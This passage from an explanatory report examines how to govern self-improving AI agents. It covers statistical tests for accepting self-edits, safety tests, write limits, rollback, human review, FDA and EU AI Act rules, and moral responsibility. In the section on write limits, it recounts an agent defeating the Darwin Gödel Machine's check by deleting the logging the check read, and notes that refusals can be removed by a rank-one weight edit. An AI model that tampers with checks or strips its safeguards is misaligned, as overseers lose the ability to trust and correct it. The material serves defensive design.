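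Versions tested on the same problems share some of the random error in their scores, and the shared part doesn't help one version beat another. Hu and Tang found that it made up roughly half of the error variance. If the same were true of the eight useless edits, the highest-scoring one would appear to gain about 0.8 points instead of 1.1.

Testing on fresh problems makes reported gains more accurate with little extra computation. Scoring the first and current instructions on 64 unused problems took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a run with the small test set used on its candidates. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. Stricter acceptance rules were less successful. On the question-sorting task, a conventional significance test rejected good changes along with lucky ones, which reduced two models' real improvement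 by 7 and 12 points.

Fresh problems eventually run out. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, propose a way to keep using one test set. The system that proposes changes learns only whether the software accepted one, and never sees a score. Its later proposals can then depend on the test set only through the sequence of decisions, and the number of possible sequences is finite. The method divides a permitted risk of error, α, among all of them:

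$$\delta = \frac{\alpha}{KN}\,w_t v_p, \qquad \Delta_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

Here δ is the share of the risk that each comparison gets, *t* the round, *p* the number of changes accepted so far and *K* the number of candidates per round. *N*, which equals $K^p\binom{t-1}{p}$, counts the ways in which the software could have accepted *p* changes by then. The weights $w_t$ and $v_p$ shrink as *t* and *p* grow. The second formula gives the smallest real gain that the test can reliably detect with *n* problems, if the old and new versions get different results on a share *d* of them. With α = 5%, eight candidates and *d* = 10%, the smallest detectable gains are roughly:

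| Stage | 500 problems | 10,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 5.3 points | 1.2 points |
| Round 10, after three acceptances | 9.8 points | 2.2 points |

A test this strict with 500 pass-or-fail problems would be too coarse to detect gains as small as SelfWrite's. Sun and colleagues tried their method on a system that tunes a classifier of forest types over 200 rounds. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under the other rules they tested were not real improvements. Their method accepted no false improvements, and its final accuracy was within 0.04 points of the best alternative. Keeping the loss of accuracy this small probably depended on having 2,000 or 10,000 test cases. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) also sets an error budget for a whole run instead of for each decision.

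### A separate test for safety

Testing on more problems doesn't help if the score is misleading. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports simulations in which the evaluator scored updates too highly. At the largest bias, a simple rule accepted harmful updates in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns, both with 5,000 samples and with 80,000. A stricter rule accepted no harmful updates, but with 5,000 samples its chance of detecting a good update was only 53% to 76%.

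A skill test is also too lenient, because it does not penalise unsafe behaviour. Designers therefore need a separate safety test that can block an update however much skill it adds. That test has to target the specific fault. A clean benchmark had not removed the inherited instruction to skip certificate checks, but Pu and colleagues report that the instruction disappeared in a run on a benchmark that explicitly penalised the vulnerability.

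Passing every safety test is also weak evidence when there are few tests. If an update passes 40 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 7% (at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Running that many on every candidate would be slow, so a designer might test only the candidate that scores highest on the skill test.

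Together, the two tests restore some of the designer's ability to predict behaviour. The predictions hold on average, in situations like those tested, and only until the next update.

### Limits on what a system may write to

Designers can set some things in advance by limiting what the system can change. SelfWrite's editing programs, for example, run without network access and cannot read the problems used to decide acceptance. Pu and colleagues recommend keeping final approval, the source of permissions and the authority to restore earlier versions out of the system's reach. Protecting the scoring code is not enough if the system can change the records that the code reads. The agent that defeated the Darwin Gödel Machine's check did so by removing the logging that the check relied on.

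Limits on the size of an edit are a weaker safeguard. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that refusals in each of 13 open chat models depended largely on a single direction in the model's hidden states. Removing one direction from a weight matrix is a rank-one edit, so SelfWrite's cap of rank 64 would allow it. A cap on magnitude would also allow it if the direction accounted for only a small part of the matrix's magnitude.

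Any write limit may also block useful changes. For example, a designer who locked MetaRSI-v1's improver for safety would have given up 5.5 of the 26.2 points the system gained over five terms.

### Stored versions and rollback

Keeping earlier versions makes it possible to reverse changes, and storage is usually cheap. The hard part is restoring everything an update changed. For example, if an agent raises a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds, its new configuration contains only the new limit. An undo program can restore the old limit only if someone recorded it beforehand.

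Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, had a language model write changes to an agent's harness for 600 tasks, each with its own undo program. They then tried every undo from many different starting states:

| Result | Changes |
|---|---|
| Improved the agent and passed the undo test | 281 |
| Improved the agent but failed the undo test | 197 |
| Did not do the job | 122 |

A rule that accepted only reversible changes would have blocked 197 of the 478 useful ones, or 41%. Many of these would have been blocked because the undo tools were poor. With the original undo operations, Sah and colleagues' own solver could reverse only 48 of the 197. Once they added operations for files, network connections and ordered lists, it could reverse 191. They tested simulated harness states, so these figures don't cover an agent's effects on the outside world.

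Memory needs the same treatment. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that restores an agent's whole memory from a snapshot, which a user can select by describing it in ordinary language. The agent also loses anything useful it learned after the snapshot. Restoring a single entry would avoid that loss but could leave copies of a bad memory elsewhere. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists places where a bad memory may survive, including summaries, search indexes, skills, permissions and stored plans.

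Some systems roll back automatically. In *MemSkill* (2026), the software stores the agent's memory skills after each round and returns to the best-scoring version whenever a new one does worse. This is quick and needs no human intervention, but the best score may be partly due to luck, for the reason Hu and Tang give.

Restoring a stored copy of an agent doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If an update makes a customer-service agent too generous and it pays out 300 refunds before anyone notices, restoring the old version prevents more of these refunds but doesn't recover the money. It also can't retract an account number that has been sent to a friend. *Always-On Agents* (2026) distinguishes restoring an agent's internal state, repairing a half-finished task and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. Undoing outside effects is the least often supported, and most of the systems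 it surveys have no record of which decisions followed from a bad memory.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption* therefore recommends identifying irreversible actions before an update goes live and applying stricter controls to them. For example, an updated agent could prepare payments for a week while a person releases them. This delays every payment but keeps errors reversible for longer.

### Approval by a person

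Human approval of each new version restores some inspection and lets a person refuse a change before it takes effect. The main drawback is the time it takes. If a review takes 30 minutes, a system that proposes one update a day is easy to supervise. A system that proposes 100 a day needs 50 hours of review each day, which would occupy more than six people full time. The company can review less carefully, review only the updates that pass automatic tests, or slow the system down.

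Reviewers also need evidence that wasn't prepared by the system under review. Pu and colleagues point out that a research agent may run the experiments, score them and write the report, so the reviewer judges the agent's own account. They cite a 2026 study in which some exploits got past a second panel of reviewers that shared no members with the first. Extra AI judges add little if they make the same mistakes. Giving reviewers the raw logs and letting them run their own tests helps, but lengthens each review. SEABench's monitoring results suggest that even then, a fault inside a tool is easy to miss.

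Approval also requires a new version to approve. A model that adapts to a long conversation changes its behaviour without changing any file, so a rule about new versions would never trigger a review.

### Two legal designs for systems that keep learning

Regulators in the United States and the European Union have tried to let products learn after release without reassessing them after every change. Both ask the maker to describe the changes in advance.

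Under a US law of December 2022, makers of medical devices can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In its guidance for devices that use AI, the FDA asks for a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the maker can carry out those modifications without a new submission if it follows the protocol.

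The maker of a program that detects strokes might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it still finds 95% of strokes in a fresh set of scans. The plan would not cover adding a function that detects tumours. It can cover automatic updates, but under the guidance, modifications should be specific, testable by the maker and within the device's intended use.

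The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Article 15(4) covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, if a hiring program learns only from the people it shortlisted and wrongly rejects a group of applicants, it never receives the evidence that would correct the mistake. Makers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and address any loops that remain.

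Article 43(4), quoted in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This assessment checks whether a system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed those changes at that stage.

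These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. According to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's regulator, they will apply from these dates:

| High-risk systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, such as those for hiring and education | 2 December 2027 |
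| Systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus clarifies a grace period for systems already on the market. In the Act's original wording, the rules apply to such a system only if its design changes significantly after their start date. A system that significantly changes its own design after that date might therefore lose its grace period.

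Suppose a hospital wants an agent that ranks patients by urgency and rewrites its own tools and instructions, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents do. The maker can say how it will test each rewrite but not what the rewrites will be. An FDA plan that permitted "any rewrite that raises the score" would not describe a specific modification, so significant rewrites would probably need new submissions. Under the AI Act, an unplanned rewrite is substantial if it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Somebody would have to check every rewrite for this and arrange a new assessment for each substantial one.

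In practice, both designs push the maker towards releasing a series of frozen versions. The hospital gets a system that someone has assessed, but improvements reach patients later.

A maker could instead declare the limits and the acceptance test without specifying the changes themselves. It isn't settled how far European authorities would accept this as "pre-determined". CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that how broadly to define the first assessment is a strategic choice for providers. A broad definition leaves more room for later updates, but assessors have less idea of what they are approving.

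Even a list of changes may not be enough when several systems work together. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital program that estimates surgical risk receives a planned update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. A second program uses those estimates to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. After the update, the estimates may fall outside the range on which the second program's maker validated it, so its alarms may get worse although nobody has changed it. This can happen without a substantial modification to either system.

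Another approach, which the EU's Joint Research Centre has studied for general-purpose models, is to measure how much a model's behaviour has changed. This could help regulators decide whether a modified model counts as a new one. It suits unforeseen updates better than a list does, but it detects only changes that the tests reveal.

CERRE also identifies a gap in the rules on who bears the legal duties. Under the Act, a company that repurposes a general system for hiring becomes the provider of a high-risk system. This rule does not fit well when an office agent that nobody deployed for hiring starts to rank applicants as part of a wider task.

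### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the moral version of this problem in his 2004 article *The responsibility gap*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone meets this condition. The manufacturer determines how the machine behaves, and an operator who follows the instructions can foresee what it will do.
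3. A learning machine can change the rules it acts on while it is in use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can in principle predict its later behaviour.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has the control that responsibility requires.
5. The machine is not a suitable bearer of responsibility either.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that its traditional ways of assigning responsibility don't cover all their actions.

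The third premise is plausible for a single action, since nobody at the laboratory could have foreseen that a particular hiking skill would disclose a particular booking reference. But inferring the fourth premise from it assumes that responsibility requires control over the individual action. Critics reply that responsibility can rest on earlier decisions that people did control. Someone chose to release a system that was going to change in ways they couldn't predict, gave it access to private records, and decided how much testing was enough. Common law has long held the keeper of a tiger liable for a bite without proof of carelessness, even though the keeper can't predict whom it will bite.

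Deborah Johnson argued in her 2015 article *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* that complex technology would lead to a responsibility gap only if people chose to accept machines for which nobody was answerable.

Matthias's argument still has some force on the question of who deserves blame. A company may test a system carefully and disclose the remaining risk, and the system may still hurt someone. Making the company pay compensates the victim but doesn't show that anyone acted wrongly. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are several responsibility gaps, and they treated the gap in culpability as separate from the one concerning the duty to explain what happened.

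Responsibility can also be hard to assign because many parties contributed. One company trains the model, another builds the harness, a third deploys the agent, and customers supply the feedback it learns from. Pu and colleagues separate three questions: which change contributed to the outcome, who had which duties, and who must explain the decision and remedy the harm. Answering the first requires stored versions, so that investigators can remove one update at a time and repeat the task. Answering the other two requires records of who approved each update and who gave the agent its permissions. Companies have to start keeping these versions and records before anything goes wrong.

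The test results also matter for responsibility. A company that releases an updating agent after 40 safety tests without a failure can work out that the true failure rate may be as high as 7%. If the agent then harms someone, the company may truthfully say that it could not have predicted that particular failure, but it knew when it released the agent that its tests had not ruled out a failure rate that high.
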